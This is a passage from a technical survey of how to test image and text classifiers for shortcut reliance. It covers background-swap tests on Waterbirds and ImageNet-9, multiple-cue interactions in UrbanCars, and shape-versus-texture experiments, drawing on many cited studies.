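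Veitch and colleagues tested the two signatures by training BERT with a penalty for violating one or the other. In one experiment, BERT predicted review scores from text in which marked versions of common words, such as "thexxxxx" for "the", carried the attribute. Reversing the marks changed as few as 1.4 percent of the predicted labels with the penalty that matched the causal direction, and at least 2.8 percent with the other. Making the mismatched penalty strong enough to help also reduced accuracy. When BERT predicted product categories from natural reviews, the mismatched penalty made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

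#### Why a signature is not proof

A classifier can have the right signature without being invariant, because the signature describes groups of examples rather than individual ones. Suppose the waterbirds in a dataset are gulls and mallards, in equal numbers on each background. A classifier recognises gulls only over water and mallards only over land, and labels every landbird correctly. It labels half of the waterbirds correctly on either background, so its answers are independent of the background within each label. But changing any waterbird's background changes the classifier's answer.

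The data may also lack some values of Z. A classifier that treats lakes and forests alike may still react to deserts, and testing it on data without deserts can't reveal this. Independence also doesn't rule out an influence of Z if the causal diagram leaves out a common cause of Z and the input.

A classifier can also violate a signature even though it is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues assume that no common cause links the unaffected part of the input to the attribute, but the product being reviewed can be such a cause. A review of a book may contain the word "novel" whatever the reviewer's sentiment. A classifier that uses this word can still be counterfactually invariant, but its answers will correlate with sentiment. Enforcing a signature would then discard useful information. A swap test avoids this problem because it changes the attribute directly.

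### When invariance carries over to new data

The practical reason to want invariance is that it can protect accuracy when an association changes. If the label causes the input, a short calculation shows how. The expected loss of a classifier is

sum over labels y of P(Y = y) × E[L(y, f(X)) given Y = y].

An invariant classifier uses only the unaffected part of X. Suppose the new data have the same share of each label and the same causal relationships, but a different association between label and attribute. Gulls still look like gulls, so the unaffected part has the same distribution within each label, and every term of the sum stays the same.

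For example, suppose a classifier mislabels 5 percent of waterbirds and 2 percent of landbirds on any background. If 23 percent of the birds are waterbirds, as in the Waterbirds dataset, its error rate is 2.7 percent regardless of how the backgrounds are distributed. The result requires the label shares to stay fixed because raising the share of waterbirds to half would raise the error rate to 3.5 percent, even though the classifier would be just as invariant.

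More conditions apply when the text causes the label. The association must be purely spurious and come from either selection alone or a common cause alone. In the common-cause case, the effects of that cause and of the unaffected part on the label must simply add. For example, they don't simply add if careful writing earns votes from people who buy books but annoys people who buy shoes. The relation between writing and votes then changes with the mix of products, so a classifier trained on the old mix can be wrong on the new one. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes a related point about invariant risk minimization, a training method that looks for relationships that stay the same across several datasets. If some relevant causes of the label are hidden, the best predictor can change even when the process that produces the label stays the same.

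Under these conditions, Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training distribution is also the best invariant classifier on the new distribution. A classifier that isn't invariant may still do better on both. For example, if sentiment influences how detailed a review is, a classifier that is invariant to sentiment can't use the amount of detail, even if detailed reviews are more helpful everywhere. Invariance gives the best worst-case performance only if the mixed part carries no extra information about the label and every attribute value that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

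In the researchers' experiments with shopping reviews, the label agreed with the sentiment in 30 percent of the training data. As they raised that share in the test data, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell sharply. At 80 percent, the one predicting helpfulness did worse than chance. Classifiers with the right penalty did better on the changed data but somewhat worse on data like the training set, where the association between label and sentiment was useful.

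### Properties that are easy to mistake for invariance

#### Information in the activations

A probe may be able to decode an attribute from a classifier's activations even if the attribute has little effect on the output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. In one version of the data, positive sentences were in lower case and negative ones in capitals. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

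When 99 percent of the training sentences had the capitalisation cue, Gemma labelled only 60.2 percent of unaltered sentences correctly, compared with 84.2 percent for the speaker cue. The speaker prefix was still easy to decode. Singh suggests that a cue does harm when its direction in the activations lines up with the label's direction. For the speaker prefix, the cosine between the two directions was below 0.01 in both models, so they were almost at right angles.

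Llama fits this explanation less well. Its cosine was equally small, but it scored about 30 points higher on sentences with the speaker prefix than on those without, which suggests that it relies considerably on the prefix. Singh also used a single random seed and fitted the probes for these cues on only 100 examples. Decoding a cue or measuring its direction cannot replace changing the cue and observing the output.

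#### Enough information to predict the label

A classifier may not use an attribute even when that attribute is sufficient for good predictions. For example, the networks that used the digits ignored the photographs joined to them. A classifier may also ignore attributes with weaker associations. In MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues used, the word "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 2.86. But *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found that BERT relied on cues for contradiction that had no such effect on RoBERTa, a similar language model trained on the same pairs.

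#### Equal accuracy across groups

The classifier that confuses gulls and mallards is equally accurate on both backgrounds but far from invariant. Conversely, an invariant classifier can have unequal accuracy if one group's pictures are harder to recognise.

#### Sensitivity to the diagnostic content

A classifier that uses the right content, such as the bird in a photo, may also use the wrong content, such as the background. If it adds up evidence from both, replacing a gull with a pigeon can change its answer, and so can replacing the sea with a forest. A test that shows it responds to the bird therefore doesn't show that it ignores the background.

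### Why an invariance test needs a partner

A classifier that labels every picture "landbird" is useless, but it satisfies the definition of counterfactual invariance for every attribute. Training for invariance can produce such a classifier. When Veitch and colleagues set their invariance penalty too high in training on sentence pairs, BERT gave every pair the same label, and its worst-group accuracy was zero. A guard model can likewise become invariant by labeling every input safe.

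An invariance test therefore needs a partner test that changes the diagnostic content, keeps everything else the same, and requires the answer to change. For Waterbirds, the partner test replaces each bird with one of the other kind and keeps the same background. The table shows how four simple classifiers would do if each swap changed either the kind of background or the kind of bird.

| Classifier | Does the answer change with the background? | Does it change with the bird? |
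|---|---|---|
| Always answers "landbird" | never | never |
| Uses only the background | always | never |
| Uses only the bird | never | always |
| Answers "waterbird" only for a waterbird over water | only for waterbirds | only over water |

Only the classifier that uses the bird passes both tests. The invariance test alone doesn't distinguish it from the classifier that always outputs "landbird", and the partner test alone would give partial credit to the classifier that needs both a waterbird and water to output "waterbird".

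A nearly constant classifier causes a similar problem. If a prompt filter blocks 2 percent of prompts before an exchange and 2 percent after it, the flip rate can't exceed 4 percent, even if every block depends on the cue. A flip rate of 3 percent would look reassuring but would mean that most of the filter's blocks changed. Testers should compare the number of flips with the number of blocks, and check that the filter blocks harmful prompts in the partner test.

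### From a changed answer to a shortcut

When a classifier fails a swap test, the argument that it relies on a shortcut runs as follows:

1. The exchanged content is not evidence for the label.
2. The exchange left the evidence for the label intact.
3. The exchange added nothing else that affects the classifier.
4. The classifier's answer changed.
5. Therefore, the classifier relies on content that it should ignore.

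The argument also assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Some language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a tester has to run each version of the input several times and compare the results. If randomness doesn't explain a changed answer, the change must come from a difference between the two inputs, which could be the exchanged content, damage to the evidence, or something that the exchange added. If the tester can rule out damage and additions, the exchanged content must have changed the answer.

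A failed invariance test shows that the classifier used the background, even if the background is legitimate evidence. To show that the classifier should have ignored it, we also have to show that the background isn't legitimate evidence. Disputes about failed tests are often about this second claim, and they don't cast doubt on whether the classifier used the background.

The within-class control and the checks for unfamiliar combinations address additions to an image. Text is often harder to edit without damaging the evidence. Veitch and colleagues changed the sentiment of reviews by replacing adjectives on a positive list with random ones from a negative list, and vice versa. If "comfortable shoes" becomes "horrible shoes", the review loses a fact that a shopper might have found helpful, so a lower predicted helpfulness could be correct.

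### When the exchanged content is evidence after all

A tester can't decide which words count as evidence for a label by checking which ones correlate with it. Eisenstein shows this with a small artificial grammar in which each sentence names a food and gives an opinion, as in "the pizza was delicious". Suppose 45 percent of the sentences praise pizza, 45 percent criticise sushi, 5 percent criticise pizza and 5 percent praise sushi. Then 90 percent of the sentences about pizza are positive. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a positive sentence leaves it positive, so a tester can vary the word without changing the correct label, even though the word is informative about that label. The correlation comes from the reviewers' tastes, and a different group of reviewers could reverse it.

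A word can also determine the label without correlating with it. Suppose "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common. Neither "great" nor "wasn't" correlates with the label, because each appears equally often in positive and negative sentences. Yet replacing either one reverses the sentiment. A tester who assumed that uncorrelated words were safe to swap would change the correct answers without noticing. Eisenstein concludes that a meaningful definition of a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the subject.

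#### A blurred bird

Content that can't change the label may still be evidence about it. A gull in front of a forest is still a gull, but if a photograph is too blurred to show what kind of bird it is, a sensible person would consider the background. In the Waterbirds training set, water appears behind 95 percent of waterbirds and 5 percent of landbirds. If the background depends only on the kind of bird, seeing water multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 19, and seeing land divides them by 19.

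Suppose the blurred bird, judged without its background, is equally likely to be a waterbird or a landbird. The best answer is then "waterbird" with 95 percent confidence over water and "landbird" with 95 percent confidence over land, so the best classifier for these data fails the swap test. If a clear view of the bird puts the odds at 10,000 to 1 in favor of a waterbird, a land background only lowers them to about 530 to 1, and the best answer is still "waterbird".

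When the bird alone is enough to determine the label, the background is redundant, so an answer that changes when the background of a clear picture is swapped is the strongest sign of a shortcut. Testers can find clear pictures by showing people the bird without its background and keeping only the pictures whose label they agree on. For blurred pictures, whether relying on the background is a fault depends on where the classifier will be used. Real gulls live near water, but Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95 percent match between bird and background in their dataset, and it may not hold elsewhere.

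#### A sentence that may be a threat

For some texts, the context helps determine the label. "I'll be at your house tonight" is friendly after a dinner invitation but may be a threat after a series of insults. If a tester treats the earlier messages as background and swaps them, the correct label can change. A classifier that uses the context correctly will then change its output, and the tester will count the change as a failure.

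This is worse than the blurred bird, because the test scores the classifier against a wrong label. A simple precaution is to have people label the exchanged texts without seeing the originals. If their labels differ from the original labels, either the exchanged content was diagnostic or the exchange damaged other content that was.

Whether a classifier should be invariant to an attribute is sometimes a matter of judgement. If enthusiasm leads a reviewer to add useful detail, a classifier that uses the detail will also respond to enthusiasm. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether such a dependence is spurious for the intended use.

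### Cues that nobody thought to vary

A passed test supports a much narrower conclusion than a failed one. It shows only that the classifier's answers stayed the same for the examples, attribute and values tested. The X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token could have passed any number of tests that varied the patient's position, and nobody could have tested for the token without first suspecting that it mattered.

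Researchers hoped that explanation methods, which indicate what a classifier based an answer on, would reveal such cues. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by adding a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs. To confirm that a classifier relied on a cue, they inserted the cue into images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They called the classifier defective if more than 85 percent of these images moved to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10 percent did for every cue.

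Heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's answer, could reveal a tag when the tester examined images that contained one. They were much less reliable for the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in normal classifiers, which could mislead a tester into reporting a shortcut that wasn't there.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use. Among people who hadn't heard about possible cues, the median rating of a defective classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three explanation methods. The explanations made them somewhat more doubtful, but they didn't clearly reject the classifier. Among people who knew about the cues, only one method brought the median down to 2. That method measures how strongly a classifier responds to a concept that the user names,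 so somebody must already have thought of the cue.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general pessimism, proposing a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and arguing that some may be effective. The researchers planted the cues in both works, so neither shows how often explanations reveal a natural cue that nobody expected.

More recently, Delzer and Bender tried to find cues with an automated method called SpRAy, which makes a heatmap for each image and groups similar heatmaps, so that images classified by the same cue should end up together. The method worked consistently only on artificial pictures in which the cue was background brightness. For four of the nine dataset versions, it produced no usable groups. In a dataset of faces with a watermark, only 20 percent of the 30 images it placed in one rare group belonged there.

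Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender usually drew the groups by hand after trying many settings. They knew which cue to look for and doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. Their conditions were unusually hard because most of the datasets had only 1,000 images, with about ten in each rare group.

Sometimes the method found a cue other than the intended one. In tissue images, it picked out a black bar that appeared in only one class, and in portraits it grouped people by background colour. A search for unknown cues is meant to find unexpected associations like these, though Delzer and Bender count them as distractions. They had no labels for these cues and didn't investigate them further. A swap test that pasted the black bar onto images of the other class could have shown whether the classifier relied on it.

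Ravuru and Srivastava combine search and testing in this way for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. They keep only the patterns that statistical tests link to a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and a third checks the result. If removing the pattern significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, they conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern.

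For classifiers trained on MNLI, this procedure confirmed reliance on nine of ten patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa. For sentiment classifiers, it confirmed none. When a text contained several patterns, however, the edits removed them together by default, so the procedure may have attributed the effect of some patterns to others. The search also covers only patterns that a language model proposes and a short program can recognise, so it would probably miss a classifier's reliance on sarcasm or an unusual tone.

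## Exchanging the backgrounds of images

Photographs suit swap tests because a program can cut an object out along its outline and paste it into another scene. The standard test of this kind uses ImageNet-9, a nine-class dataset that Xiao and colleagues built from ImageNet. The classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish, and each has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. Narrower classes would have had too few images, because the researchers could only use photographs with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is.

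A rectangle around a bird also contains some sky. To cut objects out more closely, Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. They made seven edited versions of the dataset.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | kept | from a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | kept | from a random image of a random class |
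| Mixed-Next | kept | from a random image of the next class in a fixed order |
| Only-FG | kept | black |
| Only-BG-T | rectangle covered with strips of the scene | kept |
| Only-BG-B | rectangle painted black | kept |
| No-FG | outline filled with black | kept |

Mixed-Same is the within-class exchange, Mixed-Rand is the across-class exchange, and Mixed-Next is the harsher version in which the background is always wrong.

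Networks trained on any of the three versions without objects correctly classified about 40 to 50 percent of the original test images, far above chance. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the class. The accuracy gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand measures how much a network trained on ordinary photographs relies on that information.

### How large the gap is

Xiao and colleagues measured the gap for ten networks. It was 6 to 14 points for the five trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for the five trained only on ImageNet images from the nine classes. The researchers suspected that the first five relied less on backgrounds because they had seen more images or had learned finer distinctions, but a preliminary experiment supported neither explanation.

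More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps. Of the five trained on the nine classes, the least accurate got 86.7 percent of the original images right and had a gap of 22.0 points. The most accurate, the earlier example with the 13-point gap, got 97.6 percent right. But the most accurate network also did better on the object-free images in Only-BG-T, getting 45.7 percent right compared with 41.5, even though backgrounds misled it less when an object was present. Measuring reliance by accuracy on backgrounds alone would therefore have ranked these two networks in the wrong order.

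### The worst background for each object

Tests with random backgrounds measure average behaviour. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst case, and found that for 87.5 percent of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. One insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52 percent of non-insect objects.

The 87.5 percent figure depends heavily on the size of the search. If each object is tried on the 450 test backgrounds from each of the eight other classes, the network has 3,600 chances to fail. If failures were independent and equally likely, one failure in about 1,700 pairings would be enough to produce 87.5 percent. Real failures aren't independent, as the insect background shows, but adding more backgrounds could still only raise the figure. The figure is relevant if somebody can choose the background to fool the classifier,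 but it isn't a good measure of how often an ordinary photograph will fool it.

### Choosing which backgrounds to test

A randomly chosen donor image may supply an implausible background, such as a kitchen for a fish. *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* (Liao and Chen, 2025) proposes choosing backgrounds by how closely they relate to the original scene. The program lists what a photograph contains, such as sky and trees, and adds things that often appear with them, such as a field road. It then uses the expanded list to select 32 backgrounds per image. The backgrounds come from a collection of 20,000 scenes that contain none of the nine object classes, which avoids leftover traces of a donor's object. Because these donors have no class, however, a tester can't swap backgrounds within a class as a control.

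Liao and Chen trained 250 networks on ImageNet-9 and plotted how each network's responses varied with the distance between the new scene and the original one. Three machine-learning practitioners judged from the plots whether each network was invariant, borderline or not invariant. Four networks had the same ordinary accuracy and the same worst-case accuracy, but the practitioners passed one, failed two and called one borderline. One of the failed networks gave wrong answers with high confidence.

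The choice of backgrounds affected how well the three judges agreed. The table shows their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It also shows the share of the network's units that the test images activated, which Liao and Chen use as a measure of variety.

| How the backgrounds were chosen | Variety | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.681 | 0.384 |
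| Most similar to the original | 0.133 | 0.906 |
| Spread evenly over distances | 0.667 | 0.531 |
| Expanded list of related things | 0.652 | 0.649 |

The expanded list offers a reasonable balance, but the judges' agreement doesn't show that they were right. They agreed most when the backgrounds hardly varied. Liao and Chen don't report whether the networks the judges passed later made fewer mistakes in unfamiliar places, which would be a better check.

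#### Accuracy and semantic distance

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how the effect of a new background depends on its distance from the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery and inspected each result. Into these scenes they pasted objects from 918 classes. To measure the distance between two classes, they used the final layer of a trained classifier, which holds a list of weights u for each class:

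distance(i, j) = 1 − cosine of the angle between uᵢ and uⱼ

Two classes are close if the classifier uses similar features to recognize both. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. The distance between an object and a scene is then the distance between the object's class and the class of the scene's original object.

All 35 models tested became less accurate as this distance grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. The closest pairings also contain pasted objects, so this comparison controls for cutting and pasting, much as Mixed-Same does. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position, the individual objects and scenes, and visible edges.

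The size of an accuracy gap therefore depends on how far away the donors are. A tester who takes donors from the whole of ImageNet will probably report a larger gap for the same network than one who takes them from neighbouring classes. Accuracy fell with distance on average, but it rose on a minority of backgrounds, more often ones with buildings or other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues don't know why.

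Using classifiers to define the distance and then testing classifiers against it is somewhat circular. The decline also appeared with distances based on networks trained without labels, although the researchers needed ImageNet labels to derive class distances from them. With distances based on WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, the curve had a different shape. So the result concerns classes that classifiers treat as similar, and may not hold for combinations that a person would find strange.

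Bersch and colleagues also examined the internals of a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and combines them into a single answer. They found two kinds of error that a swap test counts as the same failure. In some errors, many patches indicated the right object, and the right class was nearly always among the network's top five. A rule that sometimes promoted the second choice raised accuracy by 5.7 points, though they chose the rule on the same images they used to measure the gain. In the other kind, which made up most of the extra errors at long distances, few patches showed any sign of the object.

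### Cues that keep acting inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, state in their subtitle that image classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed. The cues are removed inside the network rather than from the picture, so this is not evidence that a swap test, which changes the picture, could miss a shortcut.

Wang and Lu run the network on a picture with the cue, such as a water background, and on a matched picture without it. At some layer of the first run, they replace the internal values at the background's location with those from the second run, and let the first run continue. With s for the score of the class that the network originally predicted, they calculate

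withdrawability = [s(original) − s(after replacement)] ÷ [s(original) − s(picture without the cue)].

A value of 1 means the replacement undoes the cue's whole effect, and 0 means it undoes none. The value was high in the early layers. In 86 to 93 percent of cases, it then fell and stayed low, typically from about 60 percent of the way through the network. By then, information about the background had spread to the locations of other things, including the bird. These percentages cover only pictures in which removing the cue had a clear effect.

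A background swap changes the picture before it reaches the model's first layer. The result is exactly the picture without the cue, so the withdrawability is 1 by definition. The finding is a problem for developers who want to block out the background at a late layer, but it does not affect the swap test.

Wang and Lu also tried erasing the background at test time. On Waterbirds, the predictions for matched pictures still differed by 36 percent as much as they had before the backgrounds were erased. The difference would have been zero if the background-free pictures had been identical. The way a tester removes a background can therefore affect the result, which is a good reason to repeat a swap test with a second editing method.

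### Models that never saw the planted correlation

The correlation planted in the Waterbirds dataset may not be the only reason models fail on it. Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 74.9 percent for standard training, and 33.4 percent for training without the two small groups in which bird and background disagree. They also tested three large models zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task, and two of these did about as badly as the network trained without the small groups.

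CLIP, which chooses the label whose text best matches a picture, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5 percent and classified 60.0 percent of all test images correctly. SAM3, which outlines whatever object a user names, reached 38.0 percent in its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, reached 70.6 percent when instructed to ignore the background.

These models can't have learned the association from the Waterbirds training set. They may have learned a natural version of it from the web, since people usually photograph gulls and ducks near water. If so, the models do use a shortcut, but nobody planted it, and rebalancing the Waterbirds training set would not affect it.

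Another possible explanation for the low scores is that the model does not associate the unusual word "landbird" with the right species. Only a swap test could distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence that the background matters is better for Qwen3-VL. Roder and Schweighofer report that its performance dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background. The pictures and the task were the same, so the model presumably uses the background unless told not to. For CLIP, they point to its much better results on Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery, where its worst-group accuracy was between 79.6 and 92.4 percent. They suggest that dogs are common in CLIP's training data and that the breeds have no strong association with any scenery. But "corgi" is also a much more familiar label than "landbird", so this comparison is consistent with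 both explanations.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently naming the factory or a contact person. They created ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every ImageNet validation image. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. Zero-shot CLIP models lost only 4 to 5 points overall, but the watermark raised their accuracy on carton pictures by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues then found a likely source of the shortcut in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these CLIP models, which also contains watermarked carton pictures.

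### Several shortcuts at once

A photograph may contain several cues that match the label, and a test that changes only one of them can give a misleading result. To study this, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset for training classifiers to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a background and a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, each of these two cues matches the type of car 95 percent of the time, independently of the other, so both mismatch in only 0.25 percent of the pictures.

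A network with standard training had an accuracy of 97.6 percent on this mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background mismatched, by 11.2 points when only the second object did, and by 69.2 points when both did. If the two effects had added up, the last drop would have been 26.5 points. Changing one cue at a time would have greatly underestimated how much the network depended on the two together, because the remaining cue was usually enough for a correct answer.

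Li and colleagues then applied methods that reduce reliance on one cue and found that reliance on the other often rose. They compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. When one method resampled the training data using only background labels, the drop for a mismatched background disappeared, but the drop for a mismatched object grew from 11.3 to 36.4 points.

This doesn't show that the network gave more weight to the object. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence, and the car always contributes +1 for the right answer. Each cue contributes +1 if it matches and −1 if it doesn't. A positive total gives the right answer, a negative total gives the wrong one, and a total of zero gives either answer with equal probability. Now suppose training removes the background from the sum and changes nothing else.

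| What mismatches | Total with both cues in use | Total without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, right | 2, right |
| Background | 1, right | 2, right |
| Second object | 1, right | 0, coin toss |
| Both | −1, wrong | 0, coin toss |

The drop for a mismatched object rises from 0 to 50 points, even though the object's weight is still 1, because the background previously made up for the mismatch. In this example, the drop for a double mismatch falls from 100 to 50 points, so the classifier as a whole has improved.

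The resampling method gave similar results. Its drop for a double mismatch fell from 68.5 to 35.8 points, almost the same as its drop for a mismatched object alone, as expected if the background no longer mattered. CutMix, a training method that pastes part of one image into another, gave different results. Its drop for a mismatched background rose from 15.3 to 45.0 points, and its drop for a double mismatch also rose, from 69.2 to 86.5. Losing a compensating cue can't explain that, so CutMix seems to have increased the network's reliance on the background.

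The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 with altered backgrounds, its background gap on ImageNet-9 shrank from 5.2 to 4.7 points, while the watermark's effect on carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that increase is only three images. The watermark's effect on accuracy across all classes shrank slightly.

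Testers can avoid the problem by changing cues together as well as separately. Two cues require three exchanges, but ten would require 1,023, so a tester has to choose the combinations that matter. Li and colleagues reduced reliance on both cues at once with a method that trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration. Accuracy on UrbanCars then dropped by 2.1 points when the background was changed, 2.7 when the object was changed and 5.9 when both were. The method requires the developer to know all the cues in advance.

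### Training on exchanged backgrounds

Developers can also train a classifier on images with exchanged backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand, in which the background is unrelated to the class. It was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on the original images when tested on images with random backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone was about 15 percent, close to chance. It was somewhat less accurate on the original images, where the background would have helped.

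AutoBackSwap, the method that Roder and Schweighofer propose, makes this practical for datasets without ready-made outlines:

1. A person marks which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contain the object in a few hundred images. For Waterbirds, 287 images took slightly over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these to locate the object in all the other training images.
3. The program cuts out each object, and an image-generating network fills the hole in the background.
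4. During training, the program picks an object at random, then a class at random, and then a background from an image of that class. It pastes them together, after rotating, resizing or shifting the object, and keeps the object's label.

Step 4 breaks the correlation without anyone having to label the backgrounds. To locate the object, the program uses one cut-off value for cutting out the bird and another for extracting the scenery, so that neither contains parts of the other.

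The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Group DRO, the training method from the original Waterbirds work, concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on data with groups of equal size.

| Training method | With the small groups | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.7% | 15.1% |
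| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and deep feature reweighting need examples in which the bird and background don't match, and without any they do worse than standard training. AutoBackSwap makes its own examples, so it hardly needs the small groups. The quality of the filled-in scenery matters little, since even filling the hole left by the bird with the background's average colour lowered the score by only a few points.

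#### Has the network lost the shortcut?

The Waterbirds test images are birds pasted onto scenery, so a network trained on pasted birds has seen images much like those in the test. It might learn to find the bird by its cut edges, which real photographs don't have. Two results suggest that this isn't the main reason for the improvement. The accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' network varied by at most 3.8 points over the five test sets that contained the object, including the unedited photographs. Roder and Schweighofer also tested AutoBackSwap on images that a generative model had produced whole. On a set of four vehicle types, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5 percent with standard training to 87.2 percent. The gains on Spawrious were less consistent. In one version worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7 to 78.0 percent, and in another it stayed at about 89 percent.

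These results make it likely that the networks rely less on the kinds of scenery they trained with, but it is less clear whether this extends to new kinds. The vehicle images show four environments (urban, highway, rural and off-road), and the test only reassigns these to different vehicles, so a network could learn to ignore all four and still be misled by a beach background. Hidayat's digits showed how much results can differ between familiar and unfamiliar replacements.

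Training a classifier against one cue can also leave its reliance on other cues largely unchanged. When Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with watermarks added to random images, the accuracy lost to a watermark fell from 25.4 to 5.8 points, but the background gap stayed at about 5 points. Roder and Schweighofer likewise warn developers not to assume that a classifier that stays accurate on new backgrounds will stay accurate under other changes.

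Errors in the cut-outs can also preserve a shortcut. If the program cuts out a duck together with the ripples around it, the ripples stay with the duck through every exchange, and the network learns to rely on them instead of the scenery. A swap test that uses the same cut-outs will also move the duck and its ripples together, so the network will pass. To find out whether the shortcut has gone, the tester should cut the objects out by a different method, use kinds of scenery that were not in the training images, and include real photographs of objects in unusual places.

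## Cues that cannot be cut out of an image

A program cannot cut surface texture, the angle of an X-ray or the make of a scanner out of an image, because these cues have no outline and affect the whole image, including the part that determines the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists scanner artifacts, imaging protocols and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts.

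Colour is fairly easy to remove, since a short calculation turns a photograph grey. For most other cues, a tester has to generate a new image in which only that cue changes. This adds a second program, the image generator, whose mistakes can look like the classifier's.

### One object's shape with another's texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. These networks scan an image with small filters and combine the results over many layers. Most researchers assumed that they built up whole shapes from edges and parts.

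The test used 16 categories, such as cat, car and bottle. The researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, keeping only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. An animal's texture was a patch of its skin or fur. A man-made object's texture was often many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. They then used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant.

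These images have no correct label. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, after reading that there was no right or wrong answer. If S answers name the category of the shape and T answers name the category of the texture, the score is

shape share = S ÷ (S + T).

People had a shape share of 95.9 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16.

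The score leaves out answers that match neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. Suppose a network assigns 11 of 100 images to the shape's category, 39 to the texture's, and 50 to other categories. Its shape share is 11 out of 50, or 22 percent, but it assigned only 39 percent of all the images to the texture's category.

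To test whether the preference came from the training data, the researchers redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for standard training. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7 percent.

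### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to tests that force a classifier to choose between two cues. A classifier may follow the more conspicuous cue in a strange image without depending on it in ordinary ones. These tests also leave out colour and don't extend to tasks such as telling flowers apart or classifying satellite images.

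They also find three faults in the images and the procedure. The transferred textures included colours and pieces of outline, so a network that followed them wasn't necessarily using texture. Style transfer also covered the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the image than shape did. And the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

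Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Each photograph had five versions:

- the original
- cut into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffled, to disrupt the overall shape
- cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled, to disrupt local shape as well
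- smoothed with a filter that blurs fine texture but mostly keeps edges
- converted to grey

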